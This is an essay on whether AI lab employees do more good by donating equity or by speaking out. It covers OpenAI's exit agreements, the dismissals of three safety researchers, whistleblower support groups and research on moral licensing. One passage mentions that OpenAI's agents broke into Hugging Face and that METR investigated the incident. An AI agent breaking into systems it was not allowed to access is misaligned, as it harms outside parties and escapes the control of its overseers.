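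Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and estimated that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise the company but wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

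Others in the field asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing, taking the money and giving it away. He said he didn't know. The donation would have had a definite value, while his freedom to speak might have mattered a great deal or not at all. But a donor who signed would have given up any chance to criticise OpenAI by name, however serious the problem.

People also suggested that safety funders compensate Kokotajlo, to make it easier for the next person to refuse. Someone else proposed funding a lawsuit instead, because a court ruling against the clause could protect every former employee at once. Insiders could donate to either effort to help other insiders speak freely.

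Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its documents. In the statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about the clause. Vox then obtained documents containing such provisions, reportedly signed by Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Gizmodo reported that some departing employees had just a week to decide.

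A company's threat to take someone's shares can work even if the company never carries it out, because it has no reason to take shares from someone who keeps quiet to protect them.

OpenAI backed down within days. On 23 May it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo probably kept his shares. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also dropped the clause from its exit paperwork and released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, unless the promises were mutual. Kwon apologised for the distress it had caused.

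OpenAI also still had leverage over former employees because they needed access to its tender offers to turn their shares into cash. Earlier offers had made it harder for them to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. In June 2024, OpenAI said that current and former employees could participate equally. In December, Fortune (2024) noted that even Dario Amodei, who was running a rival, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares he still owned.

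## What can a donation do that personal testimony cannot, and the reverse?

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement. If he had signed and donated it all, the money could have funded PauseAI US for more than four years, or Redwood Research for about three weeks. His refusal and Kelsey Piper's reporting pushed OpenAI into releasing former employees from their promises not to criticise it, which a $2 million donation probably could not have done.

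But people remember Kokotajlo partly because he succeeded. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes putting his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch. Google signed anyway, and Turner resigned. A donor who pays a researcher's salary for a year can at least expect a year of research.

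### Cheques and witnesses

| | Donation | Testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reveals nothing about the lab, but can pay people to investigate it | Can reveal facts that only staff know |
| Credibility | Suggests that the donor cares enough to pay | Depends on the speaker's job, evidence and motives |
| Scale | Ten times the money can hire roughly ten times the staff | One account can reach millions, but repeating it adds little |
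| Duration | Can pay salaries for years | Often fades from the news in weeks, unless it changes a law or policy |
| Legal risk | Very little, if the gift is lawful | Dismissal, or a lawsuit over confidential information |
| Visibility | Usually private, except for some political gifts | At least some colleagues or managers know who spoke |

If an engineer knows her team skipped a test, she doesn't disclose that by giving $5 million to an outside tester. The tester might find the flaw that test would have caught, but only if it looks in the right place and the company gives it access to the model.

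In other industries, insiders have often detected more wrongdoing than paid outsiders. A 2007 PricewaterhouseCoopers study, cited in AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, found that whistleblowers detected 43% of fraud at private companies, compared with 19% for professional auditors. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, helps lab staff who want to raise concerns, so it has an incentive to cite that figure. AI safety also differs from fraud because anyone can test a released model without seeing the company's accounts.

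Donations helped reveal how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face last summer. METR, a donor-funded evaluator, investigated the break-in and published a detailed report in August. But METR needed OpenAI's permission and needed people inside the company to explain what they knew. Its technical contact there was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired about a month later.

A named insider's warning can also persuade people without revealing anything secret. MIRI has argued for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a similar warning, CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) reported growing public alarm. Coxon's job probably explains the stronger reaction, since people expect someone at Anthropic to know how dangerous its technology is and to have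 reasons to play the danger down.

Like testimony, a publicly disclosed gift can make an insider's disagreement public. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe's $200,000 donation to Guardrails Alliance showed that an OpenAI engineer opposed the politics of the company's president, at far greater expense than signing a petition. But he had to give an interview to explain his reasons, and a donor can't use a campaign finance filing to report that a company released a model before finishing its tests.

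### Why OpenAI fired three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October. The table lists the reasons the three say OpenAI gave them, and their answers. It draws on their joint letter, Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026).

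| Researcher | Reason, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | Board members and senior executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

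OpenAI disputes this version. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including violations of clear policies on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot check its account.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation. An email to METR could therefore have looked like ordinary work to Korbak and like a breach to whoever reviewed it later. The three also denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press, an accusation they believed was circulating among staff.

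Koch, who runs AIWI, wrote the Fortune article with Turner and Amber Scorah. They pointed out that less than three weeks before the dismissals, Sam Altman had called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea. Helping people speak up is a job or a cause for all three, but their worry applies even if OpenAI acted in good faith. A colleague who cannot tell what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safer not to talk to evaluators at all.

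None of the three had gone to the press with a complaint before losing their jobs. Two say they got into trouble over contact with outside groups that was part of their work. Someone who wants to disclose a problem her managers would rather hide presumably faces a greater risk.

A quiet donation does not carry this risk. An engineer who asks her donor-advised fund to support critics of METR or Anthropic reveals no confidential information and does not have to tell her manager which group she chose. Even the OpenAI staff who openly funded Guardrails Alliance are not known to have lost their jobs over it.

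The dismissals brought the researchers' concerns to Congress. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep one of OpenAI's models paused until independent oversight existed.

US law gives limited protection to employees who speak out. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve no illegal conduct. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

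California passed an AI safety law in 2025 with its own whistleblower protections, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The main protections now cover employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may not protect an engineer who works on something else and notices a dangerous result.

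### Paying for someone else to speak

An insider who does not want to speak out herself can fund lawyers for colleagues who do. Several groups offer this legal support, and AIWI compares what three of them cover.

| Group | Legal help | Other help | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | Free advice from its own lawyers, and grants for outside ones | Court costs only | US legal issues |
| Psst | Free advice, and limited money for outside lawyers | Living costs, security, mental health care, media training and career support | Worldwide |
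| The Signals Network | Free advice, and money for outside lawyers | Much the same as Psst, but not long-term living costs | Worldwide |

LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) specialises in AI safety. Psst also runs a service called the Safe, where workers can deposit their concerns. If several people at a company have noticed the same problem, Psst can help them disclose it together, which makes it harder for the company to blame everything on one unhappy employee.

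In 2025, Jaan Tallinn's fund recommended $251,000 for AIWI, which was then called OAISIS. Koch and Maximilian Nebl, both former technology entrepreneurs, run it from within a German whistleblower charity. Its team page lists ten people, including three volunteers. AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* describes Third Opinion, a service for staff who are unsure whether a problem is serious and want to find out without revealing confidential information.

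No lab employee is publicly known to have funded any of these groups, though an engineer could already be giving through a donor-advised fund and would have good reason not to publicize it. Tallinn is the closest known case, but he is an outside investor in Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* listed AIWI's host charity among groups that other donors might support.

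AIWI puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000, which is small relative to the wealth of Anthropic's staff. An employee on the older 3-to-1 match who gives $1 million of shares could pay for at least 20 such cases. The match would supply $3 million of the $4 million total, so Anthropic's shareholders would pay most of its critics' legal fees.

There have probably been too few AI whistleblowers to spend that much money on legal fees. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter objecting to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from raising concerns. If each had needed $200,000 for lawyers, the total would have been $2.6 million.

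Lost equity is a much larger cost, and none of the three groups lists it among the expenses it covers. A donor could promise to replace an engineer's $3 million in unvested shares if her company fired her for raising a safety concern. That might persuade people to speak when free legal advice would not. But the company could easily reply that somebody had paid her $3 million to say it. A fund with fixed rules, run by people who have no say in what she discloses, would partly answer that objection. Some of the money would still go to people who would have spoken anyway.

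### Pierre Omidyar and Frances Haugen

In the best-known precedent, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages of the company's internal documents, some about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, helped fund the organisations that supported her.

Politico reported in October 2021 that Omidyar's foundation had given $150,000 to Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that supplied Haugen's lawyers, the year before. Luminate, another of his organisations, handled her dealings with the press and governments in Europe. Haugen told the New York Times that she was living on savings from cryptocurrency, so Omidyar's money was not her income.

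The order of events in 2021 helps to separate what the documents, the witness and the money each did.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 September | The Wall Street Journal begins publishing stories based on the documents, without naming Haugen |
| 27 September | Facebook pauses its plans for an Instagram for children |
| 3 October | Haugen gives her name in a television interview |
| 5 October | She testifies to the US Senate |

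Facebook paused the children's app before the public knew who Haugen was, so the documents were enough to prompt that decision. Her identity and manner as a witness mattered more afterwards, when politicians could question her. Omidyar could not have bought the documents or her testimony. His money probably helped her reach more officials and avoid legal mistakes. She might well have spoken out without it, since she had savings and was already in touch with a reporter.

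AIWI credits Haugen with much more, including a 5% fall in Facebook's share price and momentum for the EU's Digital Services Act. The shares fell that much on 4 October, the day after her interview, but Facebook also had a six-hour outage that day. The European Commission had already proposed the Digital Services Act the previous December. Her testimony may have strengthened support for it, but that effect is harder to measure.

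A lab employee who copied Omidyar would be in a more awkward position, because Omidyar had made his fortune at a different company and did not work for Facebook. An Anthropic engineer might be using Anthropic shares to fund a case against her own manager while working alongside the whistleblower. If she paid for a particular disclosure, the company could accuse her of encouraging a colleague to break a confidentiality agreement. She would be wise to support a group's general budget before any case exists, and to ask not to hear about individual cases.

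### Should some insiders give while others speak?

If money and testimony serve different purposes, not everyone needs to give both. Suppose one Anthropic engineer joined in 2022, works on billing software and has $10 million in vested shares. Another joined last year, has $500,000 in vested shares and ran a safety test whose result worries her. If each pledges the most the company will match, the first engineer's pledge produces $20 million for charity and the second's produces $250,000.

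It seems sensible for the billing engineer to donate rather than testify. She knows little about safety testing, so her testimony would add almost nothing, and losing her job could put some of that $20 million at risk. It seems sensible for the tester to testify, because her account could change a decision about whether to release a model, and charity would lose little if she never donated.

The people with the most stock tend to be those who joined early, and many of them now hold senior jobs and know the most about what the company has done. Anthropic also matches early employees' donations more generously than those of later hires. If the richest insiders give money instead of speaking publicly, the public loses some of the best-informed witnesses. Donations cannot replace what these insiders know, because outside testers cannot interview people who will not talk.

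Witnesses also need others to corroborate their accounts. If three engineers saw the same skipped test and two of them donate instead of speaking, the company can say that the third misunderstood. The third might also be less safe speaking alone than if all three spoke together. Each donor who keeps quiet therefore makes it a little harder for everyone else to speak, even if she pays for their lawyers.

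An engineer who stays in order to donate also keeps building the product that worries her. She usually defends this by saying that someone else would take her job. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel caught between the risk that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop and the risk of taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

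The strength of that defence depends on the engineer's job. If she writes billing code that the next applicant would write the same way, her staying does little harm and her donations are nearly all gain. If she is one of a few people who can make a new training method work, losing her would slow Anthropic down, and her donations have to make up for whatever she speeds up by staying. The people with the most valuable shares are often in the second position.

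### Bengio asks safety-minded staff to leave

In October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, rejected the case for staying at frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He argued that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had played down warnings about AI for years so he could keep doing work he loved.

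Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that follows human safety instructions. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it when he wrote that LawZero and groups like it lack "time, and people like you". This suggests that an engineer deciding between donating and leaving her lab might help a well-funded group more by joining it. But Bengio is recruiting, and a group with no government money might prefer a donation.

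Bengio conceded the main argument against him, that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. OpenAI's staff used that position when they argued with Greg Brockman over his political giving on the company's Slack, where nobody who had already resigned could have joined in. Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their letter on the same day as Bengio's. Even after OpenAI had fired them, they urged their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission", which is difficult for an outsider like Bengio to do.

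Turner's experience at Google supports Bengio's position, as does Coxon's. In a passage Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", with people keeping their heads down and trying to make their own work safe. An employee who stays to influence her company but never objects to anything gives up the main advantage of being there.

Some people have objected publicly and stayed in the AI industry or returned to it. Neel Nanda signed the *Right to Warn* letter and still runs a research team at Google DeepMind, according to AIWI. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter and testified to the Senate, now works at Anthropic. Their cases suggest that a general warning need not end a career in AI. Disclosing a specific fact about an employer is riskier, and many people still cannot legally do it. Google DeepMind researchers bound by confidentiality agreements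 have asked for more freedom to discuss AI's risks, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR because he thought politicians would not act while the most advanced AI work was "invisible to everyone outside the companies". Under its current rule, METR would have had to refuse a donation from him while he worked at Anthropic. But it could hire him, and he brought knowledge of how a lab's safety team works, which METR's donors could not have given it.

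## Does giving make people speak out less, more, or neither?

No one has tested whether AI company staff become quieter or more outspoken after they donate. Psychologists and economists have studied similar choices, but mostly with students who gave away a few dollars or spent a few minutes helping a charity. Their results conflict, and some of the best-known effects shrank or vanished when other researchers checked them.

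### One good deed as an excuse

An engineer who has given $5 million to a safety group might feel she has done her part and leave it to someone else to raise safety problems on her team. Psychologists call this moral licensing. After doing one good thing, people supposedly feel freer to skip another or do something bad.

The research began with *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001), which surveyed 202 Princeton students. One group judged whether five insulting statements about "most women" were right or wrong, for example that most women are not really smart. Another group judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject, and a third group saw no statements. Everyone then imagined hiring a salesperson for a cement company and rated whether the job suited a man or a woman better.

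Men who had just rejected the blatant statements leaned further towards hiring a man, averaging 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.4 and 4.6 for men in the other two groups. Women's answers hardly differed between groups. Another 39 men only rated how ambiguous the statements were, and reading the blatant ones did not have the same effect on them. The men apparently had to reject sexism themselves before they felt safe saying something that might sound sexist.

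Researchers usually report such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original d was 0.87, which means a randomly chosen person with moral credentials would give a more biased answer than a randomly chosen person without them about 73% of the time. When a large group of laboratories repeated the test with more than 3,000 people, d was 0.15, which lowers that figure to about 54%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

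In 2015 Blanken and two colleagues pooled 91 studies of moral licensing, with 7,397 participants, and found an average effect of d = 0.31. But journals prefer striking results, and a small study can usually produce one only by overestimating the effect. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, applied two corrections to a later collection of studies. The first uses the pattern of results across small and large studies to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and it gave a d of −0.05, effectively zero. The second estimates how often unremarkable results go unpublished and adjusts for that, and it gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspected that the first figure could be too low and the second too high.

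Ferguson and colleagues pooled 217 results from 31,242 people who had first done, recalled or imagined something good. They separated studies of later bad behaviour from studies of later good behaviour, a distinction that matters a lot for lab insiders. People were somewhat more likely to do something bad afterwards, such as cheating, with an effect of 0.25 (Hedges' g, a close relative of d), but one standard correction for unpublished studies reduced this to about zero. When the second act was a good one, such as donating, the effect was only 0.03, excluding studies that asked people for one favour after another.

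Speaking out is a good act that most people never do, so 0.03 is the more relevant figure for an engineer deciding whether to publish a critical essay. The figure for bad behaviour would matter more if her manager asked her to sign a safety report she knew was misleading.

### Does it matter who is watching?

People may use a good deed as an excuse to behave worse later mainly when others know about the deed. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared 115 experiments on 21,770 people according to whether anyone could see what the participants did. The licensing effect size was 0.65 when someone was openly watching and 0.13 when nobody was. After a correction for publication bias, the figures were 0.51 and −0.01.

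Rotella and colleagues explain this through reputation. Someone who has been generous in front of others can be slightly selfish next time without losing their good opinion, whereas someone who was generous in private hasn't earned that good opinion. The explanation is sensible, but the result for observed behaviour comes from only 11 comparisons involving 546 people, and the plausible range for the corrected effect includes zero.

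It also conflicts with Monin and Miller's third study, in which people with moral credentials spoke more freely even to an audience that did not know about the credentials. That study is weak evidence because it had only 21 participants, according to Kuper and Bott.

*The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014), a set of experiments on token support, found a similar split between public and private acts. One experiment used poppies, which people in Canada wear to honour dead soldiers. Some passers-by were given a free poppy and pinned it on where others could see it, some were given one in an envelope, and some were not offered one. When someone further along asked for a donation to veterans, those with a poppy in an envelope gave the most. Those wearing one gave about as little as people with no poppy.

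The researchers thought that wearing the poppy satisfied people's wish to look good, while accepting one privately made people think about whether they cared. People who showed support publicly also helped more when the researchers prompted them to consider how the cause matched their own values.

If this carries over to AI labs, an engineer who gives quietly through a donor-advised fund is unlikely to treat the gift as an excuse for silence, because hardly anyone knows about it. An engineer who tells her whole team is more likely to. Anthropic's programme is in between, because about half the staff take part and colleagues may give each other credit without knowing who gave what. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, whose political gifts appeared in public filings, still criticised the AI industry's political spending, but he is only one person.

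### A small yes, then a bigger one

Salespeople and fundraisers have long relied on the opposite tendency, asking for a small favour first because someone who agrees to it is more likely to agree to a larger one later. In a 1979 experiment described by Ferguson and colleagues, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were then more likely to sign up to give blood.

Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. One explanation is that people who have helped once start to see themselves as helpful. Ferguson and colleagues pooled 37 results from studies that asked for charitable or helpful acts and found an effect of −0.44, where the minus sign means that the first good act led to more good behaviour. They checked for unpublished studies and found no sign of a problem here, so this result is more reliable than the evidence for licensing.

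The foot-in-the-door technique would apply fairly well to an engineer who gives $50 to a safety group and then gets an email asking her to sign an open letter. It applies less well to one who gives $5 million, since that is hardly a small first favour. The technique also needs someone to make the second request. Outsiders such as journalists can ask an engineer for an interview, but they can't ask her about a skipped test they have never heard of.

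*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) reports that a 2012 study by Gneezy and colleagues found that good acts led to licensing when they cost nothing and to consistency when they were costly. That would suggest large gifts make people more willing to speak out, although Donnelly cautions that when each pattern occurs is "not well-understood".

It is also hard to say how much of a sacrifice an insider's gift feels like. An engineer who gives away $5 million in shares may have another $5 million left and may never have expected to be rich. A junior employee who gives $5,000 from her salary might feel the loss more.

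### Money instead of work

Economists have asked whether people who can easily give money do less in person. Lilley and Slonim (2013), in *The Price of Warm Glow*, gave 100 students in Sydney a choice much like the one a company match creates. Each student had $15 or $25 and 40 minutes of work folding letters into envelopes. They could keep the money or give some of it to an education charity in Uganda, and could fold envelopes for their own pay or for the charity. Every student made 24 choices under different terms, one of which then took effect.

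| What changed | Average money given | Average time given |
|---|---|---|
| Match of 50% | $5.32 | 15.5 minutes |
| Match of 100% | $6.35 | 14.3 minutes |
| $15 to start with | $4.45 | 13.0 minutes |
| $25 to start with | $7.23 | 16.8 minutes |
| Pay of 10 cents an envelope | $4.33 | 20.2 minutes |
| Pay of 45 cents an envelope | $7.15 | 10.6 minutes |

The larger match raised donations by 19% and cut volunteering by about 8%. On its own, this suggests that money partly replaced time, but Lilley and Slonim call the evidence on substitution mixed. When they changed the cost of volunteering instead, donations of money did not respond as simple substitution would predict.

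In the other rows, students with more money to start with gave more money and more time, so wealth alone could make donors look more active in every way. Those who could earn more per envelope gave more money and less time. By analogy, an engineer with a large salary and $3 million in unvested shares may prefer donating to speaking out because speaking out could cost her that money. That risk would then explain her silence, and she might have been just as silent without the donation.

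Motives also affected whether students gave time or money. With an untaxed wage of 30 cents per envelope and a 50% match on donations, a student who works for herself and donates her pay brings the charity 45 cents per envelope, while folding for the charity directly saves it 30 cents. A student who cared only about how much the charity gained would therefore never volunteer, but most students did some of both. Those whose screens showed the total value to the charity volunteered for 12.9 minutes on average, compared with 17.0 minutes for those whose screens showed their own sacrifice.

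So donors who focus on results may be more willing to replace one kind of help with another. Effective altruists try to think this way, and many of them work at Anthropic. But they would donate instead of speaking out only if they thought a donation could achieve the same thing, and donating doesn't reveal what happened inside the company.

Brown, Meer and Williams (2013), in *Why Do People Volunteer?*, used a duller task. They gave 414 students at Texas A&M University 75 minutes to drag sliders across a screen for 3 or 4 cents each. Although working for the charity and donating earnings to it were worth the same to the charity, 72% of students helped when they could only do so by working, compared with 31% when they could only donate their earnings afterwards.

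A third group could give both work and money, at equal rates. They gave away about 21% of what they earned, almost the same share as the students who could only give their work. Roughly a quarter of that came as money. Some students therefore seem to have given money in place of work, without giving more overall.

Research outside the laboratory has not settled this question. Brown and colleagues list surveys that found donations and volunteering rising together, one that found no such link, and another that found people substituting one for the other.

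### Disasters and election adverts

Yildirim, Simonov, Petrova and Perez-Truglia studied much larger sums in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* (2020). They combined records from the American Red Cross with federal data on political contributions. After natural disasters abroad, people gave more to charity and less to politics. Where heavy political advertising led people to give more to campaigns, the Red Cross received less.

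This is more convincing than an ordinary survey because donors do not choose when an earthquake happens or which adverts appear on local television. Generous people might give to both causes anyway, which would make the two look like complements in a survey. The researchers could instead see what happened to one cause when an outside event increased giving to the other.

The finding is a reason to expect super PACs and safety charities to compete somewhat for lab insiders' money. It is weaker evidence about speech, because both kinds of gift draw on the same funds. An engineer can write an essay without spending any money, though she may have limited time and attention for AI policy outside work.

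### From pocket change to a career

Suppose 10 out of 100 engineers would speak out if they gave nothing. The table below uses a standard formula to convert each effect into the number who would speak out after giving. The formula treats speaking out like the behaviour in the experiments, which is a big assumption, so the numbers show only how large the effects are.

| Evidence | Effect | Would speak, out of 100 |
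|---|---|---|
| Monin and Miller, original result | 0.87 | 2 |
| Large replication of the same test | 0.15 | 8 |
| Blanken and colleagues, 91 studies | 0.31 | 6 |
| Kuper and Bott, two corrections | −0.05 to 0.18 | 7 to 11 |
| Ferguson and colleagues, good acts only | 0.03 | 10 |
| Rotella and colleagues, nobody watching, corrected | −0.01 | 10 |
| Rotella and colleagues, someone watching, corrected | 0.51 | 4 |
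| Foot-in-the-door studies | −0.44 | 20 |

The more carefully researchers corrected the general evidence on moral licensing, the closer their estimates came to no effect. Public gifts and direct requests might still change people's behavior a fair amount, in opposite directions.

I would put little weight on any of these figures when predicting whether someone will risk her career. A student in these experiments could lose a few dollars or some of the experimenter's good opinion, while an engineer who discloses a specific failure could lose her job and millions in shares. With that much at risk, a vague feeling of having already done her part seems unlikely to decide whether she speaks out. The second choice in an experiment also often comes minutes after the first, whereas an engineer may donate months before she discovers a problem.

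The experiments are more useful for low-stakes dissent, such as asking an awkward question in a staff meeting or signing a petition, where a small influence can change whether someone speaks up. Such dissent can still have real effects, as the Slack argument over Greg Brockman's political giving probably did. If giving made each employee slightly less likely to join an argument like that, too few might join for an executive to notice.

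### Who gave and who spoke?

A few insiders have both donated and spoken out. The table sorts the named people whose records are reasonably clear. A gift counts if it funded AI safety work, including campaigns for AI rules.

| | Known to have spoken out | Not known to have spoken out |
|---|---|---|
| Known to have given | Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe and Jason Wolfe (OpenAI) | Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele (OpenAI), Daniel Ziegler (Anthropic) |
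| Not known to have given | Daniel Kokotajlo, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), Jacob Coxon and Benton (formerly Anthropic), Alex Turner (formerly Google DeepMind), Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), Evan Hubinger (Anthropic) | Nearly everyone else |

The examples in this section deliberately exclude some well-known people. Jaan Tallinn is an outside investor, and Brockman's money went to a group that opposes many safety rules. Dario Amodei has given away shares and often warns about AI, but he runs Anthropic, so he faces little of the risk an employee faces. Igor Babuschkin signed the statement attacking Anthropic, but Anthropic competes with xAI, his former company, and the size of any safety grants he has made is not public.

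The two people in the top left corner are far too few to show a trend. Wolfe criticised Leading the Future before he gave to its opponents, whereas Cerón Uribe explained himself to WIRED after his donations had appeared in public filings, so his giving may well have led him to speak. Disclosure rules could have this effect more generally, because a reporter who finds an engineer's name in a filing will call and ask her to comment. A gift from a donor-advised fund would not prompt such a call.

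Everyone in the bottom left corner spoke out, but their risks differed. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign an agreement. Nanda signed an open letter and kept his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their letter only after OpenAI had fired them, when they had less to lose.

### Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

Anthropic researchers Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger publicly warned in September 2026 that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of failing to act responsibly. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. He kept his job and, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, considered current models low-risk.

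Hubinger's warning that his own industry has a better than one in ten chance of killing everyone is clearly criticism, but it was about the future and the whole field, while Coxon accused two companies of behaving badly now. Hubinger's job, or shares he may hold, might explain the difference, or he may simply believe what he said. A month later METR, which takes no money from lab employees, also judged the current risk from Anthropic's models to be low.

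The reports of Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings do not mention what either has done with Anthropic shares, including whether they have given any away. Coxon may still own vested stock and could become a large donor after the lockup ends. Hubinger may have pledged half his equity under the match or none of it. Either might belong in the top row of the table, and so might several of the others.

### Why donors could look braver than they are

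The table leaves out anonymous giving. An engineer who gives privately and speaks publicly therefore appears to have only spoken, and one who gives privately and says nothing appears to have done neither, which puts her in the largest group. The table could be missing more than 2,000 donors or future donors from Anthropic's donation programme alone, though many of them may be giving to causes other than AI safety.

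The table also leaves out private dissent. Wu or Steele may have argued with OpenAI's leaders for months on Slack, but they would count as having spoken out only if somebody leaked the messages. The totals also depend on what counts as speaking out. If signing a petition is enough, the 394 OpenAI employees who signed Pacing the Frontier would far outnumber everyone else in the left-hand column.

Even a complete table could mislead, because worry about AI probably leads people both to give and to speak out. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, 100 are very worried. Half of the worried staff donate, compared with 10% of the rest. Only worried staff speak out, and 40% of them do so if giving has no effect on whether they speak out.

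| | 140 donors | 860 non-donors |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 50 | 50 |
| Speak out if giving has no effect | 20 (14%) | 20 (2%) |
| Speak out if giving halves the chance | 10 (7%) | 20 (2%) |

Donors speak out about six times as often as non-donors even when giving has no effect on whether people speak out. In the last row, giving stops half of the donors who would otherwise have spoken out, yet donors still speak out about three times as often as non-donors. A researcher with perfect records of who gave and who spoke out would get the wrong answer unless she also knew how worried each person had been beforehand.

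The error could also be in the opposite direction. Senior staff own more stock, so they tend to have more to give, and they may also have more to lose by speaking. If they gave a lot and said little because of their seniority, giving would wrongly appear to silence people.

### A test using the match

A researcher needs something that makes some people give more for reasons unrelated to how they feel about AI. Anthropic created something close to this when it made its match less generous for staff who joined after 2024. An engineer who started just before the cutoff is probably much like one who started a few weeks later, but has a far stronger reason to pledge.

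The study would compare how often two groups of staff criticise the company: those who started in the months just before the cutoff and those who started just after it. It would adjust for any gradual trend by starting date. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. Researchers could run a rough version without knowing who gave, because the terms depend on when someone joined, and many engineers list that date online.

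Public criticism is too rare to be a good outcome measure, however. If 2% of one group and 4% of the other spoke publicly, a simple comparison would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic is unlikely to have hired that many people so close to the cutoff. Milder dissent would be easier to measure. If 30% of one group and 45% of the other had raised a safety concern with a manager, around 160 people in each group would be enough. A real study would need more, because it would also have to separate the effect of the cutoff from ordinary trends in hiring.

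Staff would have to answer a confidential survey, and an outside university should run it, since few people would tell their employer how often they hold back criticism. The survey could ask whether they had objected in a meeting, refused a task, signed a petition, or talked to a journalist or a lawyer. It should also ask about concerns they had decided not to raise, to distinguish employees who kept quiet about a problem from those who had seen nothing wrong.

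Suppose 70% of the earlier group and 40% of the later group have pledged shares, while 27% of the earlier group and 30% of the later group have raised a concern. The earlier group's more generous match would have reduced dissent by 3 percentage points. Dividing that by the 30-point difference in pledging suggests that each extra pledge lowers a person's chance of raising a concern by 10 points.

That last step assumes the match affects dissent only by persuading more people to pledge, which is probably false. Someone who would have pledged on either set of terms has more charity money at stake under the 3-to-1 match, and that alone could make her more careful about speaking out. The 3-point difference is therefore safer to report. It would measure the whole effect of a generous match, which is also what a company designing one would want to know.

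Several things could spoil the comparison:

- Candidates who cared a lot about giving may have hurried to join before the terms changed. An unusual bulge in start dates just before the cutoff would be a warning sign.
- Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a much higher valuation in early 2025, so new hires may have received fewer shares for the same pay. The researchers would need to compare the size and price of grants on each side.
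- Differences between autumn and winter recruits could have nothing to do with the match. Repeating the comparison for staff who joined around the end of 2023, when the terms did not change, should show no jump.

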